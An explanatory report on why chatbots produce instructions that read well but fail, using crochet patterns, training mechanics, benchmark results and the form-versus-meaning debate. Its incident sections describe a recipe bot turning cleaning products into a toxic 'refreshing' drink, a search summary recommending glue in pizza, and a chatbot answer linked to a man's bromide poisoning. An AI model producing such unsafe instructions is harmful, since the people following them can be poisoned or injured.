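# Why chatbots write instructions that look right but do not work, and whether they understand what they write

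## How a chatbot writes instructions

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers typed requests with text produced by a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing. People often ask chatbots how to do things. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and had a language model sort the messages by topic. About 8.5% of the messages were requests for how-to advice. Recipes were counted separately, so the share of requests for steps to follow was somewhat higher. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and 8.5% of that is more than 200 million.

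Some of the instructions chatbots write do not work. A common explanation is that a language model is a kind of autocomplete that learns what instructions look like but not what they are about. Crochet patterns are an example simple enough to check by arithmetic.

### A round that looks right

Many crocheted toys start as a flat circle, worked outwards in rounds. American patterns describe this with two abbreviations. An "sc", or single crochet, is one stitch worked into one stitch of the round before. An "inc", or increase, is two single crochets worked into the same stitch, so it turns one stitch into two. Once Upon Cheerio's *How to Read Crochet Patterns* (2025), a designer's guide for beginners, gives the usual opening, shown below in compact notation.

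| Round | Instruction | Stitches used | Stitches made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 sc into a ring | none | 6 |
| 2 | inc x 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | (1 sc, inc) x 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | (2 sc, inc) x 6 | 18 | 24 |

Suppose a chatbot writes round 3 as "(2 sc, inc) x 6 (18)", where the last figure is the number of stitches the crocheter should end with. The abbreviations and brackets are right, and 18 is the correct total for a third round. But each repeat uses three stitches, so six repeats need 18, and round 2 left only 12. The crocheter reaches the end of the round after four repeats, with 16 stitches. With 18 stitches to work into, the round would have made 24, which is the correct total for round 4. The chatbot has combined the instructions for round 4 with the total for round 3.

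The form of this line consists of its observable features, which are the words, their order and the layout. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that form alone cannot yield meaning, define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, such as objects, actions and intentions. For example, "inc" refers to a movement of the hook and the extra stitch it leaves. Lines that look different can have the same meaning. The Woobles, a seller of crochet kits, prints round 3 as "[sc, inc] x 6", and Once Upon a Cheerio prints it as "(sc, sc-inc) x 6 times", but both produce the same 18 stitches. A small difference in form can also change the meaning greatly, as in the faulty line, which differs from a good one by a single digit.

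Instructions are plausible if they read like competent instructions of their kind. They are valid if following them achieves the stated goal, and incoherent if their steps contradict one another or need something that earlier steps did not provide. The faulty round is plausible but incoherent, because it needs six stitches that nobody has made, so it is also invalid.

Coherent instructions can also fail. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had language models write procedures for everyday goals, including selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. In one model's steps, a notary drafted a notice, the seller posted it to the co-owners, and the parties then signed the transfer. Each step follows from the one before, but the model left out the 30 days during which the co-owners may come forward to buy. Chang and colleagues call such an error a critical failure, meaning it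 is serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. A reader can find the fault in the crochet round with a pencil, but would have to know the sale procedure already to notice the missing 30 days.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In a vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A chatbot turns such predictions into an answer by running a loop:

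1. The program joins the user's request to a standing text from the developer, the system prompt, and splits the whole into tokens.
2. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token.
3. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and goes back to step 2.
4. The loop stops when the pick is a special token that marks the end of the answer.

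The pick in step 3, which engineers call sampling, is usually random. A program that always took the most probable token would write generic and repetitive text. If it drew tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities, it would sometimes pick odd ones, because each is unlikely but there are many of them. Developers balance these two problems with a setting called temperature, which adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature sharpens the differences between them, and a high one flattens them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words in the example are almost equally probable.

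In the circle example, suppose the text so far ends in "Rnd 3: (" and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.05. With no temperature adjustment, about one pattern in twenty will get the wrong digit, "2". The loop has no step for erasing it, and every later token depends on the text that includes it. When the model reaches the total, 24 would fit the bracket, while 18 would fit the third rounds of other patterns. A lower temperature makes this error rarer, but it doesn't help when the model gives the wrong digit the highest probability.

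### What the training measures

The probabilities come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. In the first and longest stage, next-token prediction, they feed the network existing text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at that position, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

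loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. Training averages this loss over long stretches of text and changes the weights to lower the average.

During training, a model might give a probability of 0.9 to "Rnd" and 0.05 to "Round" where the pattern's designer wrote "Round". Elsewhere, it might give 0.9 to "2" and 0.05 to "1" where the designer wrote "1". The loss is 3.0 in both cases, although a chatbot that repeated the first mistake would only head its rounds in a different style, while one that repeated the second would ruin the circle. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to training by imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wrote that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant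 ones, such as the choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to give probability to everything people have written, including bad texts.

Training still favours correct counts. In a correct pattern the right digit is the actual next token, so a model that could work out the stitch count would have a lower loss than one that could not. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from the example "Nine plus nine makes" that a model must either do the sum or have memorised it to predict the next word well. But training gives correct counts no extra weight, and in a line of a crochet pattern the tokens that carry the format outnumber the one digit that the round depends on.

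Training also differs from use in the text the model continues. Jurafsky and Martin explain that during next-token training, the model always predicts from the real text up to that point, even if its previous guess was wrong. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. A collection of patterns that work contains few examples of what to write after a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the reasons imitation can produce poor text.

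### What post-training, reasoning and tools add

A network with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no further training, which continued the sentence with invented political history.

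Developers turn such a network into a chatbot by post-training. They first train it on requests paired with suitable answers. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.

The next stage of training uses human ratings, which change what the training measures. Stiennon and colleagues built an early version for summaries of Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a second network to predict which of the two a person would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to raise the second network's score, which applied to the whole summary rather than to each token. Judges preferred this model's summaries to ones written by people 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%.

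A rating of the whole text can penalize a wrong digit that ruins the instructions more heavily than an unusual heading, but only if the rater notices the digit. Someone who reads a crochet pattern without crocheting it is mostly judging how plausible it looks. Raters can prefer false answers. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public set of ratings, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer says that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". In an earlier project, paid raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their own raters, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

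Automatic checks remove the need for a rater. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the right one and reward a match. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. For round 3, the model might write that 12 stitches are available and each repeat uses two, so there are six repeats, and that each repeat makes three stitches, so the round has 18. It then predicts the number in the bracket from text that includes those figures.

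There is some theory for why this helps. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, studied models that had to predict whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity). One miscounted bit spoils the answer, much as one missed increase spoils a round. When long demonstrations were rare in the training data, next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation. Subsequent reward-based training (reinforcement learning) enabled the models to generalise, and their responses grew longer as they learned.

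Rewarding a model for correct how-to instructions is difficult because it requires a way to check them. Jurafsky and Martin describe rewards for keeping to a length, including certain keywords or using a given file format. These rewards test only form, so a model can earn them even when the content is wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that for most household procedures, no program can carry out the steps and report the result. A model that describes how to replace a kitchen faucet, for example, cannot test its steps by replacing one.

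Tools let a chatbot check some of what it writes. It can write a call to a search engine, a calculator or another program, and the result is added to the text, which the chatbot continues as before. Piper had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found a screenshot of the error message on Piper's computer, read it and fixed the fault. A chatbot could also write a short program to count stitches, which would immediately reveal the error in round 3. But someone would still have to make the toy to find out whether it stands up, as crocheters did with ChatGPT's patterns in 2023.

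### Three claims in one word

In 2026, a typical chatbot still writes one token at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far, and its training still starts with next-token prediction. "Autocomplete" is a fair description of how it produces text, but the word leaves out the training that rewards whole answers, the reasoning the chatbot writes out, and the results it receives from tools.

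People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether to call chatbots "autocomplete". Piper says it is false to describe the finished chatbots as guessing which word is likely to follow another. A reader replied under the article that they are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts the probabilities and almost all the information was already in the network. The dispute is hard to settle because people who call a chatbot "autocomplete" are making three separate claims at once, about how developers trained the model, what it represents internally, and how reliable its output is.

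The claim that chatbots are trained to predict the next token is true of the first stage of training and less true of later stages. When developers reward a complete answer, the model has no existing text to match, so "prediction" is an odd name for what it is learning, although it still outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Training a model to predict the next word does not imply that it holds only statistics about which words follow which. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares that inference to saying that people doing sums must be thinking about reproduction, because evolution selected their brains for it. He also cites stronger evidence. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it keeps a running count of the characters in the line, stored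 as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares the count with the space available. Nobody programmed this count, so the study shows that training that begins with next-token prediction can produce an internal record of a task's current state. Whether a given model keeps such a record of the stitches in a crocheted circle would have to be checked in that model.

The claim about reliability is that the output cannot be trusted, and the other two claims do not settle it. A pocket calculator adds reliably without understanding what the numbers count, and crocheters who know what an increase is still lose count. That is why patterns give the stitch total at the end of the round, and Once Upon a Cheerio tells readers whose total is wrong to go back and check for a missed increase.

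## Generated instructions that failed when people followed them

### The narwhal and the snowman

In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a crafter named Alex Woolner asked it for a crochet pattern for a stuffed narwhal. She followed the pattern exactly and posted the result on TikTok, where people named it Gerald. The Daily Beast's *ChatGPT Keeps Imploding Because of Crochet. (Seriously.)*, published that February, described the body as a squat pellet and said the tusk looked like a pouf of hair.

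Parts of the pattern were right. It used the usual crochet shorthand and called for a body, a tail, a fin and a tusk. Janelle Shane, a writer who experiments with AI, told the Daily Beast she was impressed that ChatGPT remembered which animals have which parts, even when it got the shapes wrong.

Some of the faults were visible in the text of the pattern. Its instructions were to attach the tail without stuffing it, and to make one fin and then attach it "on either side of the body". The fin step is incoherent because it needs a second fin that no step makes, so Woolner made two. The squashed body is harder to spot in the text, because each round can follow correctly from the one before and the finished body can still be shaped like a pellet.

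Lily Lanario, another crocheter, asked ChatGPT for a snowman pattern. It began well, with a ball that narrowed at the top and widened again into a second ball. But the pattern kept adding balls, and Lanario gave up after a handful because she could see no end to them. A duck pattern worked better, and the result looked like a rubber duck once she had embroidered a beak and added the eyes that the pattern lacked. She thought a person could certainly get a decent pattern out of ChatGPT, with some interpretation in the later stages.

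The mathematician Daina Taimina, who worked out how to crochet models of curved surfaces, suspected that the requests were too vague. So the Daily Beast's reporter asked Woolner to try again, and this time she specified the dimensions, colours and brand of yarn. The second narwhal was worse. Some rows called for more stitches than the piece had, the pattern never finished the body or the tail, and Woolner ended up with a large stuffed triangle. This is only weak evidence against Taimina's explanation, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random and Woolner tried the detailed request once.

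An older model had failed in a more regular way. In 2019 Shane trained a predecessor of ChatGPT's model on several hundred crochet hat patterns. When people made its hats, the fabric ruffled and curled and used enormous amounts of yarn. If a pattern keeps repeating the flat circle's instruction for round 3, with an increase in every second stitch, each round has 50% more stitches than the last. The totals then run 12, 18, 27 and about 40, where a flat circle would have reached only 30. The extra stitches can't lie flat, so the edge ruffles. Shane blamed the training patterns, in which hats get bigger with each row; the model had copied this growth without controlling its rate.

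Margaret Wertheim, a science writer who co-runs the Institute For Figuring, told the Daily Beast that such systems have no sense of the pattern "being an object in physical space", and she did not expect useful patterns for a long time. The institute's *Crochet and AI* (2023) adds that the objects ChatGPT describes are often physically impossible to make. The toys support only part of this. Some rows of the second narwhal were impossible to crochet as written, but Woolner finished the first one, and the duck looked like a duck. A misshapen toy also cannot show what the model represented internally.

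### Running a pattern as a program

Crocheting a toy to test its pattern takes hours. *CrochetBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a quicker method, a program called CrochetPARADE that can check a crochet pattern and draw the finished object. Someone must first write the pattern in the program's strict notation, in which the repeats of a third round look like `[sc2inc,sc]*6`. The program stops with an error message if the pattern breaks the notation's rules or calls for a stitch where it can't go.

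The benchmark, or standard test, consists of 6,085 published patterns, most labelled easy or intermediate, in 55 categories. Li and colleagues tested nine models that accept both pictures and text on four tasks based on these patterns.

| Task | What the model had to do | Results without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch recognition | Name the stitches in a photograph | Best score 61 out of 100 |
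| Instruction selection | Choose the matching pattern from four | Best model 69% correct; guessing gives 25% |
| Instruction generation | Write a pattern from a photograph | Best text-overlap score 4.93 out of 100 |
| Translation | Rewrite a correct pattern as a program | 5–8% of whole patterns ran, for the three commercial models |

The patterns that models wrote from photographs were much like Woolner's. One photograph showed a seven-pointed star in blue and brown. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote orderly patterns with a list of materials and the right colours, but GPT-4o's star had four points and Claude's had eight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recognised the seven points, but its pattern still produced a distorted shape.

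The text-overlap score, called BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a model's pattern shares with the published one. It is a poor guide to whether a pattern works, because a good pattern in different words scores low, while a wrong digit in an otherwise identical pattern barely lowers the score. Li and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2-VL 7B, on the published patterns, and its score rose from 1.67 to 5.64, higher than any of the commercial models. Its layout and vocabulary improved, but its patterns still contained frequent stitch-count errors and malformed repeats. The researchers judged this by reading the patterns and give no count of errors before and after, so the training may have reduced the errors somewhat, but it clearly did not remove them.

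In the translation task, the model received a complete, correct pattern in ordinary crochet language and a photograph of the finished object, and had to rewrite the whole pattern as a CrochetPARADE program. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced programs that ran for only 5 to 8% of the patterns, and those programs seldom drew the right object. The models' average scores for similarity between the drawing and the photograph were between 0.14 and 0.22, while Li and colleagues consider about 0.6 a good match. That comparison is rough, since even a computer drawing of a correct pattern would look unlike a photograph.

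The figure of 5 to 8% is the success rate for translating correct crochet patterns into a programming language that few people use, not for writing the patterns. The most common errors were stitch names that the program does not recognise and unpaired brackets. A crocheter might have understood the text despite these errors. Larger models invented more stitch names than smaller ones did. This error stopped 72.0% of the programs from the largest Qwen model and 18.9% of those from the smaller one. Two of the small models produced more programs that ran than the commercial models did, but mostly by copying the examples in the prompt.

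Li and colleagues recorded only the first failure in each program, so a misspelt stitch near the top could hide a counting error further down. They told the models to output only code, so the models could not write out the stitch counts first. The models also could not run a program, read the error and try again. The makers of all three commercial models have since replaced them.

A smaller test, in which models translated one line at a time, also points to the unfamiliar language. Most models got fewer than 15% of the lines right near the start of a pattern and 55 to 65% later on. A simple explanation is that models had more examples of the language to work from later in a pattern. Li and colleagues argue for a more complicated one, in which early mistakes spread and later success is partly luck. But in this test, every earlier line the model was given was correct, so there were no mistakes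 to spread.

Dias and Karim, in *Translation of User Crochet Patterns to CrochetPARADE syntax using Large Language Models*, tested this more directly, using five small open models and 109 patterns. Without examples, no model translated a single pattern correctly, and some invented meanings for the program's name. With three examples in the prompt, the best model got 24.3% right. After training on about 95 of the patterns, the best got 74% right on patterns it had not seen, with the correct stitches in the correct numbers. The patterns were simpler than CrochetBench's, so the percentages can't be compared directly. Still, the rise from zero to 74% with so little training suggests that much of the initial failure came from unfamiliar notation. A typical mistake was writing "slst" for a slip stitch, where CrochetPARADE uses "ss".

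Here too, all five models still made mistakes after training, sometimes writing a row that needed more stitches than the previous row provided. The crochet round at the start of this report has the same fault, and no change of notation would make such a row possible to crochet.

A hobbyist's trial avoids the notation problem because it used ordinary crochet shorthand and the tester made the toys. In ABCrafty's *Can AI Write Crochet Patterns?*, a craft blogger asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for patterns for a ball and then a mushroom, supplying the first three rounds as a sample of the format she wanted. She judged only Gemini's ball a success. This is weak evidence because the post is undated, doesn't give model versions, and covers one person's experience with four patterns.

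The stitch totals in all four patterns add up, so a person checking the arithmetic would have found no mistakes. ChatGPT's ball came out flat, like a macaron, because it had too few rounds. If a single crochet is about as tall as it is wide, a ball 24 stitches around needs about 12 rounds, because the distance along its surface from one end to the other is half its circumference. ChatGPT's pattern had nine rounds and Gemini's had 11. Gemini's mushroom had a stem so thick that the toy looked like a doorknob.

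ChatGPT's mushroom had the better shape, but its pieces did not fit. The instructions were to sew the stem to the centre of the cap's underside, but the cap had only an opening there. The blogger counted 30 stitches around the cap and 16 at the top of the stem. As printed, the cap ends with 24, which is still too many. She joined the two by working two stitches of the cap into each stitch of the stem. The count was correct within each piece, but the pattern included no total for checking one piece against the other.

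### A recipe tool and cleaning products

Bad instructions about food can do more harm than bad instructions for a yarn toy. In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched the Savey Meal-bot, a web page that used a language model to turn leftovers into recipes. Users had to enter at least three ingredients. According to TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*, the tool ran on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI also used for ChatGPT.

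People soon typed in things that are not food. The political commentator Liam Hehir entered water and two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Newshub (2023) reported that the tool returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", with the instruction to "serve chilled and enjoy the refreshing fragrance". Others got recipes that used glue and ant poison. None of the reports describes anyone making any of these recipes. Hehir said "you'd have to be a real idiot to do it", but he thought a check for dangerous ingredients would not be hard to add.

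A sensible cook would have refused to write the recipe the tool was asked for. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom’s Famous Mustard Gas*, whose title names the wrong gas, found that the tool would not leave out any ingredient, and that it combined radishes, Oreos and the cannabis extract CBD in one salad. The tool was meant to use up leftovers, but it treated cleaning products the same way and produced a cheerful recipe for a poisonous drink.

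Foodstuffs, the parent company, said a minority had misused the tool. It also said it had built in rules to keep out items that aren't ingredients. Those rules failed in Hehir's case, so the odd input was only part of the problem. When TRT World tried the tool later, it got a chicken pasta dish from pantry staples and a message about invalid ingredients from a list that included fabric conditioner. The company could fix this fault without changing the language model, at least for the items it thought of.

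### Glue from a joke

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. One of them advised a user whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a comment posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. At least one person followed the advice on purpose. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* links to an article by Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter who made the pizza.

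The user asked an ordinary question in good faith, and the model took its answer from a joke online rather than inventing it. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's explanation from later that month, says the feature differs from a chatbot because it searches the web and shows only information that top results support. Google wrote that some overviews had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from discussion forums.

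The company described a related problem with an answer about how many rocks a person should eat. Hardly anyone had asked that question before and few serious pages discussed it, so the search turned up a satirical article that a software company had republished on its site. The overview repeated it accurately. In both cases the error was taking the source seriously, so checking the answer against the source would not have revealed it.

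Glue might hold the cheese on the pizza, which was the user's stated goal. The advice fails because the pizza also has to be fit to eat, a goal people don't think to state. Much of what makes a recipe valid is unstated in this way. Human readers on Reddit supplied the missing goal themselves, so they could tell that the original comment was a joke.

Google said it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts in answers where they could mislead. Fortune (2024) reported on 12 June that the glue advice was still appearing, by then with news coverage of the original error as its source.

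### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old American man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

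A man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) noticed that all the advice concerned sodium, and decided to cut out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The hospital's first blood test wrongly showed too much chloride, because the standard method can mistake bromide for chloride. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

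The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not know exactly what it told him. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. It noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. It also did not ask why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would do.

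If the man received a similar answer, it may have contained no false statement, since bromide does replace chloride for some purposes, but it did not warn against eating bromide. He supplied the rest of the plan himself, including the purpose, the dose and the three-month duration. It is therefore uncertain how far this was a failure of instructions and how far he built a dangerous procedure from an answer to a different question. A chatbot that asked what the substitute was for would have had a good chance of stopping him.

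Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson first pointed to a clause in the company's terms saying that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the company also told the magazine that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

A doctor can supply the context missing from a chatbot's advice if the patient asks in time. In an undated post on Biomedical Odyssey, a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a hospital resident describes a patient who received a dramatic recommendation from a chatbot based on a mildly abnormal test result. The patient trusted the recommendation but asked the doctor about it before acting.

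### Different faults, and no error rate

No single safeguard would have prevented all of these failures. A program that counts stitches would have caught the impossible rows in Woolner's second narwhal but missed the ball that came out flat. A list of permitted foods would have kept cleaning products out of the recipe tool and glue out of the pizza sauce, but it would not have applied to a general question about chloride. Better judgement about jokes would have helped only Google. Taimina's advice to make the request more specific would probably have helped the man who took bromide more than it helped Woolner, because the man's question may never have mentioned eating.

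The cases also can't show how often chatbots' instructions fail, because people noticed them for being strange. Woolner's video had more than 600,000 views within a month, and a well-made narwhal would probably have attracted fewer. The recipe tool had created about 88,300 different recipes by the time it closed in March 2025, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), and the press described a handful of poisonous ones. The tiny failure rate these figures imply is meaningless, because many of the poisonous recipes came from people who were trying to get them, and no reporter went looking for ordinary failures, such as a casserole that leaves the chicken undercooked.

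Foodstuffs' *PAK'nSAVE Savey Meal-bot* (2023) lists the ingredients people entered most during the first weeks: potatoes, then carrots, cheese, onion, pasta, rice and broccoli. To find the error rate that mattered to those people, someone would have had to cook a random sample of the whole recipe collection, or at least check every step in the sampled recipes.

Google reported finding violations of its content policies in fewer than one in seven million distinct searches that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover potentially harmful or obscene material, so the rate might not include a summary that gives the wrong oven temperature. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate in its tests as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the search results. It gave no accuracy figure for either.

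## The view that chatbots learn form without meaning

One explanation could account for both Woolner's narwhal and the recipe for toxic gas: the models had learned how instructions read but nothing about yarn or cleaning products. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) had already argued more generally that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They were objecting to researchers and journalists who said that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 understood language. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Koller had proposed a peer-reviewed paper to end an argument she kept having on Twitter, but that the argument continued. The paper won an award at its conference, and one critic, Julian Michael, replied with a long blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus*.

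### Why text alone might not be enough

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression, such as a word or sentence, and i is the communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to convey by using it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Listeners do this partly from the expression's standing meaning, which is the same in every context, and partly by guessing what the speaker intends.

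In round 2 of the crocheted circle, the standing meaning of "inc x 6" is to work two single crochets into each of six stitches. The designer intends the circle to grow to 12 stitches and stay flat. A crocheter who knows the standing meaning can follow the line, and one who also knows what the designer intended can correct it if a digit is missing. Someone who knows only the form could still copy the line into the right place in another pattern.

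The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model, as Bender and Koller use the term, is a system trained only to predict text, so its training data contain nothing but form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the things it relates to.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

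Most of the dispute is about whether form carries too little information to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller argue that it does by imagining a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The meaning of a program is what it does, a function from inputs to outputs. The model gets the code but never an input or an output, and then has to run a program and report the result. They call the test ridiculous and say that is the point, because the training data lack what the model would need to pass it. They make the same point with a model that gets English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

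They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about children, but it has less bearing on a network trained on far more words than any child hears.

Their evidence about models came from BERT. On a test of reasoning about arguments, BERT scored surprisingly well until Niven and Kao added negated versions of the examples, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. Its score then fell to the level of guessing, which showed that in this case, at least, the good score had come from form.

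### An octopus gives advice

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

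Bender and Koller think the octopus could make small talk without being found out. People exchange messages about the day's events mostly for company, so a reply only has to fit with what came before. A doesn't act on the reply and has no reason to compare it with anything on the island.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. The octopus cannot build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It may have noticed that these words appear in the same kinds of sentence as "nails" and "mangos", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. The reply contains nothing A could use to improve the catapult. She may well accept it, but only because she assumes that someone has read her instructions and liked them.

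Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, although the bear might kill A before she notices. She needs instructions that work with the sticks she has, so praise or a reply that merely sounds like advice won't help. In the terms used for crochet patterns, the instructions have to be valid and not just plausible, which is enough for small talk.

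In 1980, the philosopher John Searle told a similar story about a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Searle assumed that the answers were good enough to fool everyone outside the room. Bender and Koller instead predict that, under a sensitive enough test, a system trained only on form will write answers that reveal its lack of understanding.

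The bear example is an imperfect test of that prediction. Bender and Koller note that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, and many people who know what a bear is wouldn't know how to fend one off with two sticks. The octopus has also read only two people's messages, while a chatbot's training text includes advice from people who have encountered bears. A chatbot could easily draw a useful answer from that text even if, as Bender and Koller argue, it can't learn meaning from it.

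On the Institute For Figuring's website, Margaret Wertheim uses crochet to draw a related distinction between "sense", which a pattern has if it is coherent on the page, and "sense-ability", the knowledge that the pattern is meant to produce a physical object. The equation of a straight line, y = mx + b, has both for someone who can work with the symbols and knows that they describe a line. ChatGPT's instruction to attach one fin to both sides of the narwhal lacked sense. The ball that came out flat even though every stitch total was correct is a better example of missing sense-ability.

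Her distinction adds something to Bender and Koller's, because a model could connect every abbreviation with the right movement of the hook and still lose track of the animal the pattern is meant to make. But it describes the faulty patterns better than it explains them, because a human beginner who knows that a ball should be round can also stop three rounds too early.

### The stochastic parrot

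Most people now refer to this view by the phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) examined the possible harms of building ever larger language models. Much of the paper concerns energy use and prejudice in the training text, but they use the phrase when explaining why people mistake a model's output for meaningful language. They argue that readers habitually make sense of words by guessing at the writer's beliefs and aims, even when there is no writer, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". The model itself is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

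In one of Bender and colleagues' examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them", and the Israeli police arrested him. They expected such errors to be even harder to notice in longer, more fluent output. The same worry applies to a repair guide whether or not the model understands anything, since a person who bluffs fluently is dangerous for the same reason.

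They also tied meaning to responsibility. They wrote that steering a model towards a certain style or topic does not give it communicative intent, and that one way to see the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of its output. A cookbook's author and publisher can answer for a dangerous recipe, whereas OpenAI pointed to its terms of use after the bromide poisoning.

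The phrase soon spread beyond this argument. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society considered it for its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Critics of AI now often use it to say that chatbots only repeat their training text. Others take it as an insult. Researchers told Quanta Magazine that the field had split into camps for and against the paper, and one left Twitter because of the stress.

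Literal repetition does not explain the failures well. If ChatGPT had copied somebody's pattern, its narwhal would probably have looked more like a narwhal. The 2021 wording is harder to dismiss, but it combines a claim about meaning with a claim that the model stitches text together haphazardly. The second claim is about mechanism, which researchers can check. Claude, for example, keeps a running count of the characters in a line, which is not haphazard.

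### Words that nobody meant

A newer argument, in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), rests entirely on intentions. It starts from sentences that can mean two things. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the equipment. Most people would judge what she said to be false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. So her intention determines what she said, even when another interpretation would make her words true.

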